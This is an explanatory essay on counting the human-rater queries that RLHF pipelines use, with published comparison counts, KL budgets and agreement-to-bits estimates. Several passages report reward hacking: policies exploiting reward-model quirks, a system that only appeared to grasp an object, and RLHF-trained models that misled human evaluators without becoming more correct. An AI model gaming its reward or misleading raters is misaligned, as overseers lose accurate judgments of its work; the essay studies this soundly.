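# Counting the query budget that reinforcement learning from human feedback spends on its raters

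## What counts as a query to a human rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of language models use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but a person comparing two answers can usually pick the better one. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. It is now a common late stage in training chat assistants.

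RLHF pushes a model towards output that people approve of, so in computer security terms it can be described as a search for outputs that a particular group of people will accept. The strength of that search depends partly on how often those people answer. A second model does most of the grading, so the query count depends heavily on whether it includes that model's grades.

### The pipeline

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible outputs for each prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models in three steps.

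1. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, the starting point against which one measures later change.
2. Contractors read several outputs for the same prompt and ranked them. The team then trained another model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer.
3. The policy produced fresh outputs, the reward model gave each one a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of outputs that scored well. The prompts for this step came with no human labels at all.

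Step 2 needs a rule that turns choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which ties the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to the gap between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Only the gap affects the probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the other response's score.

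Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, with raters comparing outputs of the newest policy and the developers training a new reward model on those comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, though most of their comparisons involved outputs of policies from step 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which set the pattern for the pipeline, Christiano, Leike and colleagues kept training the policy while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model updated.

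### Which judgments count

Christiano and colleagues wrote of queries to the human and aimed to use as few as possible. For each query, a contractor compared two video clips of one or two seconds each and typically answered in three to five seconds. With about 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

From here on, a query to a rater means one occasion on which a human judges model output and the answer is used in training. The most common kind is a comparison, in which a human judges which of two model outputs is better. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good, and those answers went into the training data as an even split, so they count as queries. Raters could also declare two clips incomparable, but the team discarded those pairs, so they don't count.

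Writing an example answer does not count as a query, because the contractor has no model output to judge. Having a person grade the finished model for a research paper does not count either, provided that nobody trains on the grades. When the reward model grades an output of the policy, that output is called a scored output, and the grade is never a query to a rater.

When a contractor ranks four outputs, that ranking yields six ordered pairs, and the reward model can train on all six. Counting pairs therefore gives a query count six times as high as counting rankings for the same work.

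### How RLHF resembles a black-box attack

The security literature that counts queries most carefully concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. An attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) use "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker can only submit inputs to the classifier and read its responses. They note that real services often restrict attackers further, by capping the number of queries or returning only a label. Under those limits, they still fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service.

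The attacker usually works by trial and error, submitting a slightly altered picture, keeping the alteration if the response shows that it helped, and trying again. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives the current textbook form, in which a budget Q caps the number of queries and each query returns either the classifier's confidence in its labels or only the label. Attacks that use only the label are called hard-label attacks. In the hard-label problem of *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker starts from one correctly classified picture and must get it classified under a different label, chosen in advance, within Q queries and without altering the picture by more than a threshold ε.

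RLHF has a counterpart for nearly every part of an adversarial attack on a classifier. The training algorithm takes the attacker's place, the raters take the classifier's, and the raters' approval is the target label. A rater's answer also carries about as little information as a hard label. Some rating forms record how strongly the rater prefers one output, but according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Developers also limit how far the policy may drift from the reference policy, much as ε limits how far the attacker may change an input.

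Attackers can also prepare an attack on a surrogate, a model that imitates the target. The reward model is a surrogate for the raters, and the pipeline's schedule determines which strategy RLHF resembles more. If developers collect every comparison before step 3 begins, no rater ever responds to an optimized output, and the process looks like an attack prepared on a surrogate and then used on the target. If they go back to the raters after each round, it looks more like an attack by repeated query, because what the raters judge next depends on what they approved before. But the new comparisons also improve the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons gathered throughout training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. A later comparison therefore gives the optimizer more information about the raters and also corrects some of the reward model's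 errors. A plain count of queries doesn't separate these two effects.

### Where the resemblance is loose

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that RLHF is adversarial even if nobody intends harm. Developers run RLHF to make a model more useful, and they pay the raters to answer. But according to the essay, a system trained to maximize an overseer's verdict is under pressure to exploit the overseer's mistakes, and the "adversary" may be just the routine procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The essay seems right about the direction of the pressure, but it leaves open how much of the resulting change consists of exploited mistakes.

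Much of the change may be real improvement. A rater who approves of an output may be correct, whereas a classifier that has been successfully attacked is wrong by definition. Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. Those gains include the effect of imitating example answers in step 1, so one can't credit them all to the optimization in step 3, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that approval comes mainly from tricking raters.

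The attacker in *GuidedRay* uses all Q queries on a single image, whereas RLHF spreads its comparisons over thousands of prompts to train one policy that then answers every prompt.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The analogue of ε needs a unit. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For one prompt, with π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, it is

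KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words, draw an output from the new policy, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over many draws.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one blunt and one polite. The reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and the trained policy gives the polite one with probability 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the order matters. In practice, RLHF puts the trained policy first.

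The unit is the nat, which comes from using the natural logarithm. One nat is the information gained by learning that an event of probability 1/e, about 37%, has happened. It equals about 1.44 bits, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss. The shift towards politeness was therefore a little over half a bit.

If the new policy gives only outputs from some favoured set, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, its divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q), where q is the share of the reference policy's outputs that fall in the set. The divergence is 4.6 nats if the set covers 1% of those outputs, and 10 nats if it covers about one in 22,000.

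Developers either penalize divergence during training or cap it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the capped version as maximizing the expected reward-model score while keeping the average divergence across prompts to at most K. They treat K and the number of comparisons, M, as separate budgets that a developer can set independently. For example, a developer could collect ten million comparisons and still let the policy move very little.

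### Score, approval and quality

An output can be measured by its reward model score, by whether human raters approve of it, and by its actual quality, such as whether a program runs or a summary is accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) bases its study on this distinction, with separate symbols for the reward used in training, the verdict of human evaluators under time limits, and correctness.

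A response can score highly without being one that raters would approve of, because the reward model predicts their judgments imperfectly. According to the FAR.AI essay, language reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, which no rater would approve of, and developers penalize KL divergence partly for this reason. Christiano and colleagues met a milder case with the video game Pong. In place of raters, they used a program that chose whichever clip earned more points, and they trained the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the start. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Lambert makes a related complaint about how developers grade reward models. They measure how accurately the model predicts choices, which he calls "a proxy for a proxy", and this is different from the quality of the resulting policy.

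Most research on this gap uses no human raters. Experimenters treat a large model's judgment as the gold reward and train smaller reward models to predict it. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. These experiments measure the difference between score and approval well, but they can't measure the difference between approval and quality because the gold reward stands in for both.

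That second distance is why the word "attack" fits. The FAR.AI essay describes a training process that produced the appearance of grasping an object, which was enough to satisfy the human judges. Wen and colleagues found something similar in language models. After an ordinary RLHF run that nobody had designed to mislead, human evaluators approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

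The count below measures how much pressure the optimizer puts on the raters' approval. A high-scoring output that no rater would endorse counts as wasted effort, even if it causes trouble elsewhere. An approved output counts in full whether it is good or bad, since the optimizer had to find it in the same way. The count therefore measures how hard the search was, not how much harm it did.

### Four quantities and two first answers

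The budget could be the number of comparisons, the information in those comparisons, the number of scored outputs, or the divergence in nats between the final policy and the reference policy. When raters often disagree, the comparisons contain less information than their number suggests.

A single invented pipeline will carry the arithmetic. Its numbers describe no real system.

| Invented pipeline | Value |
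|---|---|
| Prompts that raters saw | 25,000 |
| Comparisons | 50,000 |
| Agreement between two raters on the same pair | 73% |
| Outputs scored by the reward model | 1,000,000 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 10 nats |

A natural reading of the table is that the budget is small. Raters made two comparisons per prompt and never saw most of what the policy produced in training. On this reading, everything the reward model can reveal about these particular raters came from their 50,000 answers, and running it a million times adds no new answers. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as reducing the need for human feedback in this way, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

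The other reading is that the budget is large. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it gave twenty scores for every comparison a rater made. Similarly, someone who attacks a classifier through a surrogate can run the surrogate as often as the hardware allows, and cares only whether the result also works on the target. If the reward model is a good copy, the raters will probably also approve of an output it scores highly, so the million trials were effectively trials against the raters.

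The small count may leave out some of what a reward model uses to predict people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, built their reward models from general-purpose language models, which had already been trained on a great deal of human writing before they were given any comparisons. The large count has a different problem, which the gibberish shows: some unknown part of the million trials went into finding quirks of the reward model that no rater shares, and those trials have no bearing on the raters. The 10 nats avoid both problems because they measure only how far the policy moved, but for the same reason they can't show how much of that movement was towards things that raters approve of.

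## Counting the comparisons that raters made

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI released a large set of human judgments on short summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, counted 64,832 comparisons in it, excluding their evaluation data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a later study that reuses the release, works with 177,467 comparisons, 92,842 from the training part and 84,625 from the validation part. This total is about 2.7 times as large because the release also contains a batch from outside the reward models' training data and many judgments collected mainly for evaluation. For the number of queries that influenced the policy, 64,832 is the better figure.

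Most published counts need similar sorting before one can set them side by side. The steps, in order, are these:

1. Find the unit that the paper reports. It may be prompts, comparisons, or rankings of several outputs.
2. Convert rankings to pairs, and keep the number of rankings next to the number of pairs.
3. Separate the answers that trained the reward model from those held back to test it, and drop any answers that the developers threw away.
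4. List each round of collection with its own count.
5. Add the human evaluations that decided which checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) or which training setting the developers kept, on a line of their own.
6. Leave out labels that an AI system made.

The count covers one policy at a time. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of seven Atari games and used 5,500 queries for each, so the budget is 5,500 queries rather than the total of 38,500.

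### Rankings and single choices

Ouyang and colleagues measure their InstructGPT reward-model datasets in prompts, with 33,207 for training and 17,887 for validation. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine, so the training set held between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs. The paper reports that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude, which would fit rankings of about five outputs, with ten pairs each and some 330,000 pairs in total. The easiest mistake is to quote the 33,000 prompts as comparisons, which makes the count too low by a factor of about ten.

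The same mistake can also inflate a count. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an assistant at Anthropic on about 162,000 comparisons. The reinforcement learning step used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 more that a language model had written. Nobody had judged any output for those 369,000, so counting all 506,000 prompts as queries would roughly triple the real number.

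If each prompt went to one contractor, InstructGPT's contractors made 33,207 rankings. Converting those rankings to pairs does not give a budget of 330,000 queries either, because the ten pairs from one ranking are not separate answers. If a contractor ranks output A above B and B above C, then A ranks above C without another comparison. Four outputs form six pairs, and six independent answers could combine in 64 ways, but four outputs can be ranked in only 24 ways.

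When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as separate items, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed that. A fair entry for InstructGPT gives both the 33,207 rankings and the roughly 330,000 pairs, and treats the strength of the signal as somewhere in between.

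The conversion is different when raters only pick a winner. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models to continue stories in a given style and to summarize, and asked raters to pick the best of four outputs. Each choice yields three pairs, rather than the six a full ranking would give, because the winner beat each of the other three but the order of the losers is unknown. Their 5,000 choices for a style task make 15,000 pairs, and their 60,000 choices for a summarization task make 180,000.

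Secondary sources are unreliable on these details. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the work of Ziegler and colleagues among projects that collected rankings, and a reader who took this literally would count six pairs per answer and double the total. It also describes the InstructGPT format as scores from 1 to 5 on six or more outputs, followed by a ranking. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, report rankings of four to nine outputs and a quality scale from 1 to 7. These errors do little harm in a history of the field, but they are a good reason to take every figure from the paper that first reported it.

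### Held-out, repeated and discarded answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. They collected 21,548 comparisons, trained their final reward models on about 16,000, and kept the remaining 5,500 for evaluation only. Each comparison took a contractor about ten minutes. The contractor rated the trustworthiness of the references, marked how well they supported each claim, and gave several partial ratings before choosing the better answer. Only the final choice went into training, so each task counts as one query.

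Nakano and colleagues decided when to stop training the reward model by checking its accuracy on 5,500 held-out comparisons, so these comparisons affected the result without being used as training examples. They belong on a separate line, next to the human evaluations of step 5.

In some projects, subtracting the held-out share from the total undercounts the comparisons used for training. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, usually three, and averaged their scores. Each model learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, with a different 1/e of them (about 37%) held out to check it. If the resamples were independent, about 5% of the comparisons would be missing from all three, or some 270 of the 5,500 queries for an Atari game. Subtracting 37% would remove about 2,000 answers, most of which trained at least one of the models.

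Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different raters to measure agreement, and they include the repeated judgments in their totals. For every hundred distinct queries, they collected 95 labels from the queries judged once and 25 from the five judged repeatedly, or 120 in all, so their 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 distinct sets of four outputs. Each repeat counts as a query, though it adds less information than a judgment of a new set. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

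Some datasets combine repeated judgments of the same pair into one. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and takes a majority vote wherever several judges rated the same pair of answers. That leaves 2,396 comparisons over 160 contexts, or about 15 per context, which is the number of pairs among the six models in the data. The judges may well have given more than 2,396 answers, but the number cannot be recovered from the merged file.

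The totals leave out discarded answers, so they understate how much work raters did. Bai and colleagues let raters grade how strongly they preferred one response, then dropped ties and every comparison with the weakest grade. They kept all the stronger grades, so *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use alignment data, overstates the filter when it infers that a pair stayed in only if one response was considerably better. Ziegler and colleagues report that their labelling contractor, Scale AI, mixed test questions into the work and threw out data from people who did badly on them, so the human effort was somewhat greater than the number of labels in the paper suggests.

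In about 44% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, raters compared a model's summary with one written by the Reddit poster. These still count as queries because one of the two summaries came from a model.

### Rounds of collection and evaluations that steer

A total that isn't broken down by round doesn't show whether the raters ever saw optimized outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive reward models, each on all the labels collected up to that point. The comparisons they list by source policy total 10,790 for the first model, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and 64,709 for the fourth. The last total is 123 short of their headline figure, a difference too small to matter here. Because the sets are cumulative, adding them together would count the earliest labels four times and give 164,558. The new labels in each round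 were 10,790, 31,124, 5,231 and 17,564. In the final set, 14,680 comparisons, about 23%, included at least one summary from a policy already optimized with reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues separate their rounds more clearly. They gathered 86,000 comparisons of outputs from a model not yet trained with RLHF. Another 54,000 compared outputs that a reward model had picked as the best of several samples, most often 16. Only the last 22,000, or 14% of the total, compared outputs from RLHF policies, which the team updated about once a week for some five weeks.

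*Llama 2* (2023) reports the largest of these collections. Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. Later batches were generally bigger, because more annotators had joined and the existing ones had become faster. As the chat models improved, the comparisons also became harder to judge, and annotators more often marked the two responses as nearly equal in quality.

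The strongest evidence that rounds matter comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who spent the same number of labels in two ways. In one version, raters judged only outputs of the starting model. In the other, raters judged the current policy throughout training, and the team fitted the reward model 20 times. The number of labels wanted after n of the policy's N training episodes was

l(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀) · (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

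where L₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts and L is the final total. Halfway through, three quarters of the labels beyond L₀ should be in, so raters do most of their work while the policy is still changing quickly. With 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the summaries of the continuously updated version 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. On the simpler style tasks, with 5,000 labels, the two did equally well.

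In the same experiments, doubling the number of labels did not reliably help. The summarizer trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 on news articles, 62% to 38%, but lost to it on Reddit posts, 40% to 60%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that results vary a good deal between training runs, so both the gain from updating and the lack of a reliable gain from doubling are uncertain.

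Christiano and colleagues went furthest in mixing collection with training. For each Atari game, they gathered 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, then asked for more at a falling rate as the policy learned. They also drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent raters the pairs their reward models disagreed on most. Comparisons chosen this way aren't quite equivalent to comparisons chosen at random, and in some of their tests random choice worked better.

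Human evaluations count when a developer acts on them. Nakano and colleagues compared a couple of limits on KL divergence for their largest model by asking people which version gave better answers, and used the results to guide the limits for the two smaller models. They chose the sampling temperature, which sets how random the outputs are, in the same way. This tuning produced many comparisons, which they added to the reward model's training set rather than waste them. Bai and colleagues also trained on comparisons from head-to-head tests between their models. Raters made each of these comparisons once, so each counts once, even though it was used for both evaluation and training.

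Evaluation votes that never reach the reward model but help decide which model to keep should be counted on a separate line. If a team uses 4,000 votes to choose one of four checkpoints, those votes affect the model only through that one choice. Adding them to the comparisons would overstate their effect, but leaving them out would hide a point at which raters' approval shaped the result. Ziegler and colleagues collected judgments from three raters on each of 1,024 prompts for each pair of finished models, or 3,072 judgments per pair. These would count only if the team had used them to decide which model to keep.

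### The published counts from 2017 to 2023

The table applies the rules to the best-documented projects. The figures marked "about" for Ziegler and colleagues, InstructGPT's pairs, and the conversations of Bai and colleagues come from the arithmetic above or from averages the teams report. The last two rows are not published counts.

| Project | Year | Unit reported | Comparisons | Prompts | Per prompt | Rounds |
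|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 2017 | queries | 900 | none | – | continuous |
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 2017 | queries | 5,500 | none | – | continuous |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 2019 | best-of-four choices | 5,000 choices (15,000 pairs) | about 4,200 | 1.2 choices (3.6 pairs) | one, or continuous |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | best-of-four choices | 60,000 choices (180,000 pairs) | about 50,000 | 1.2 choices (3.6 pairs) | one, or 20 reward-model fits |
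| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | comparisons | 64,832 | – | – | 4 |
| Nakano and colleagues | 2021 | comparisons | 21,548 (about 16,000 in training) | – | – | many small ones, pooled |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | prompts | 33,207 rankings (about 330,000 pairs) | 33,207 | 6 to 36 pairs | mostly one |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | comparisons | about 162,000 | about 40,000 conversations | about 4 | 2, then about 5 weekly updates |
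| *Llama 2* | 2023 | comparisons | over 1,000,000 | – | – | 14 weekly batches |
| Invented pipeline | – | comparisons | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2 | – |
| Users of a deployed product | – | verdicts on single outputs | none | – | at most 1 verdict per output | continuous |

These rows are history. The newest describes models from 2023, and nothing in them shows how many comparisons a developer uses today.

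The count grew more than a thousandfold in the six years between the first row and *Llama 2*. The rows are less alike than that comparison suggests, because some queries took raters much longer than others. Contractors answered the 5,500 queries for an Atari game in roughly five hours. At ten minutes each, the comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected add up to about 3,600 hours. That is about 4 times as many queries but about 700 times as much human time. A comparison that took ten minutes probably gives more information about what raters want, but it still adds only one to the count.

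The number of prompts depends on what counts as a prompt. Bai and colleagues collected judgments during conversations, which typically contained about four comparisons each, one for each assistant turn. Counting a whole conversation as one prompt therefore gives about four comparisons per prompt. For reinforcement learning, though, the team treated the text up to each response as a separate prompt, which gives about one comparison per prompt. Both definitions are defensible, but applying different ones to two identical projects would make one appear to collect four times as many comparisons per prompt as the other.

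Relatively few people made these comparisons. Five contractors supplied about half of the data for Nakano and colleagues, so each probably made around 2,000 comparisons. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors for examples, comparisons and their main evaluations. If RLHF searches for outputs that a particular group will accept, then in these projects the group was a few dozen people, and a handful of them had far more influence than the rest.

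The invented pipeline's 50,000 comparisons are separate judgments of pairs, so they need no conversion. The total is in the range of the older entries, a little below the summarization projects of 2019 and 2020. Counting prompts instead of comparisons would wrongly halve it to 25,000. If the raters had ranked five outputs for each of the 25,000 prompts, a developer could advertise 250,000 pairs, although the raters had made only 25,000 rankings.

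### AI labels and undisclosed counts

Some preference data comes from AI systems. *BatGPT* (2023) describes a chat model whose developers first collected preferences from people and then had other AI systems choose between the same answer options. The AI choices have the same format as the human ones, so only a label of origin distinguishes them in a combined file. Like reward-model scores, AI choices don't count as queries to raters. If AI systems had made 30,000 of the invented pipeline's 50,000 comparisons, its human count would be 20,000.

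Labels from an AI judge do not count as queries to people, so a pipeline that moves from human raters to AI judges can have more labelled pairs than before and fewer queries to people. But the judge may have been trained on human comparisons, in which case its labels partly reflect those raters' preferences, and the developer who uses it benefits from queries that somebody else paid for. Those queries belong to the judge's count. It is better to list them separately, where the number is known, than to ignore them or add one for each label the judge produces.

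Public datasets do not fill the gap in the table after 2023. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (October 2026) uses the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (January 2026) uses data from 2023, including 32,980 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. After deduplication, each prompt had one vote. These human judgments are useful, but they don't show how many queries any company used for its own model, and a public vote counts toward a model's budget only if someone trains on it.

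When a developer publishes no counts, an outsider can still estimate a range from the hours that raters worked. A hypothetical team of 100 raters working 30 hours a week for ten weeks would work 30,000 hours. At ten minutes per comparison, the pace of Nakano and colleagues, they would produce 180,000 comparisons. At four seconds, the pace of Christiano and colleagues, they would produce 27 million. These estimates differ by a factor of 150, nearly all of it from not knowing how long one judgment takes. A developer could help outsiders narrow this range, without revealing the data itself, by publishing the average time per judgment, the number of rounds, and the share of labels that came from AI.

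### Feedback from the users of a product

People who use a deployed system also judge its outputs. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, or they accept or ignore a line of code that an assistant suggests. These reactions count as queries to raters if the developer trains on them. They aren't comparisons, because the user sees only one output. The table therefore lists them in a separate row, and the number of paid comparisons shouldn't include them.

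About 80% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors ranked the outputs, so the customers made no queries in this sense.

Product feedback can far outnumber paid labels because users provide it for free as they use the product. Suppose a chatbot has a million users a day, who each read five answers and rate one answer in a hundred. That makes 50,000 ratings a day, as many as the whole invented pipeline collected. A coding assistant would collect even more, since every suggestion draws a reaction, even if the user just keeps typing. If a million users each see 20 suggestions a day, they produce 20 million reactions a day, or 400 times the invented pipeline's total of paid comparisons.

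Each verdict is much less useful than a comparison by a trained rater, because the user has to judge a single output against a standard in their head, and people are bad at keeping such standards steady. Ziegler and colleagues first tried asking raters for scores from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted during training as people got used to a better policy. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A thumbs-up is simpler than a score out of ten, but the user still has to decide what counts as good enough.

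Other weaknesses come from the setting. Few users press the buttons, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A programmer may accept a suggestion because it is faster to fix than to write from scratch, or ignore a good one because of an interruption. Nobody checks these judgments, whereas Nakano and colleagues put prospective contractors through a paid trial and had all of them judge about 100 comparisons that the researchers also judged. An advantage of single verdicts is that a thumbs-down can mark an answer as bad outright, while a forced choice between two poor answers still produces a winner. Chatbot Arena deals with this by letting voters say that both answers are bad.

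Weak labels can still be useful in bulk. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters' low-confidence answers improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was better than leaving them out. Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. *Decoding Alignment* notes that this data relied on community votes to show what people preferred. Those votes were not queries to raters, because people cast them on posts written by other people and not on a model's output. But they are much the same kind of plentiful, careless signal as a thumbs-up, and the team thought them worth using before the paid comparisons.

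Product feedback comes from the users whose approval the developer wants, while paid labels come from contractors who stand in for them. If the developer retrains on users' reactions every few days, users also keep judging the newest policy, which makes the process more like an attack that queries its target repeatedly than one prepared on a surrogate. Many noisy answers from users after every change could then steer the policy further towards what users accept than fewer careful answers from contractors. The size of this effect depends on how much of the feedback goes into training. A thumbs-down that only appears on a company's dashboard does not count as a query unless someone uses the dashboard to decide which version to keep, in which case it belongs with the evaluations of step 5.

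## Estimating how much information each comparison carries

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, and the invented pipeline's 50,000 comparisons carry at most 50,000 bits. They carry less in practice because raters are inconsistent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes a label's entropy, meaning how unpredictable it is, from the information it carries about the two outputs. If a bored rater chooses by tossing a coin, the label has one bit of entropy but carries no information about which output people prefer.

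### How often raters agree

Developers can estimate the noise in comparisons by giving the same pair of outputs to two people and measuring how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, who labelled none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, and the researchers agreed only slightly more often, at 73%.

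In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which they call poor. That figure reflects differences in what the two groups wanted as well as carelessness.

The wording of the question affects agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately and also give a single overall preference. Agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on overall preference.

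Agreement also falls when the outputs are close in quality. The researchers in the summarization project agreed about 80% of the time when a model's summary was compared with a human one, and about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same optimized policy. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern among experts judging long answers, who agreed much more often about three clearly different systems than about six that included several similar ones. So comparisons collected late in RLHF, between two outputs of an already good policy, probably carry less information than early ones.

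Some recent figures look much worse, partly because researchers calculate them differently. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. But Jha counts a tie as a separate label, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either judge was indifferent, so this figure isn't directly comparable to their 72%.

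Raters also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Where the original preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

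### From agreement to bits

Suppose that each pair has a majority answer, the one most raters would give. Each rater gives it with probability q, whichever output it favours and whatever the other raters do. Two raters agree if both give the majority answer or both miss it, so their rate of agreement is

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the invented pipeline, a is 0.73, √(2a − 1) is 0.678 and q is about 0.84. Two such raters both give the majority answer 70.4% of the time and both miss it 2.6% of the time, which adds up to the 73% agreement rate.

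The noise in each answer costs H(q) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

A label therefore carries at most 1 − H(q) bits. With q at 0.84, H(q) is about 0.64, so each label carries at most about 0.36 bits and the 50,000 comparisons carry at most about 18,000 bits.

Here q is how often a rater matches the majority view, which is 84% of the time. Two raters match each other only 73% of the time because both are fallible. Using 0.73 for q is a common mistake that gives 0.16 bits per label and about 7,900 bits in total, less than half the right answer. A reward model can predict raters' choices better than the raters predict one another's, because it would match 84% of individual labels if it always picked the majority answer.

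| Who agreed with whom | Agreement (a) | Match with majority (q) | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training contractors | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second group | 77.3% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, raters | 72% | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, researchers on the hardest pairs | 65% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, researchers on the easiest pairs | 80% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
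| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.53% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | 61.65% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Invented pipeline | 73% | 0.84 | 0.36 |

By this estimate, the two separate answers in *Safe RLHF* carry about three times as much information as the single overall answer. The table omits Jha's experts because the formula only works for two-way choices with agreement of at least 50%, the rate expected if both raters chose at random. It also omits the 63% agreement from Bai and colleagues because the formula assumes that both raters come from the same group.

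The repeated labels of Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough test of the assumption that raters err independently. A single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched them 77% of the time. If the researchers are as fallible as the raters, the formula gives each rater a q of 0.83 and the majority of three a q of 0.92, and predicts that the majority would match the researchers 78% of the time. If the researchers are always right, so that 72% is each rater's accuracy, the predicted match is 81%. The measured 77% is closer to the first prediction, but a sampling error of a few points would make the two hard to tell apart.

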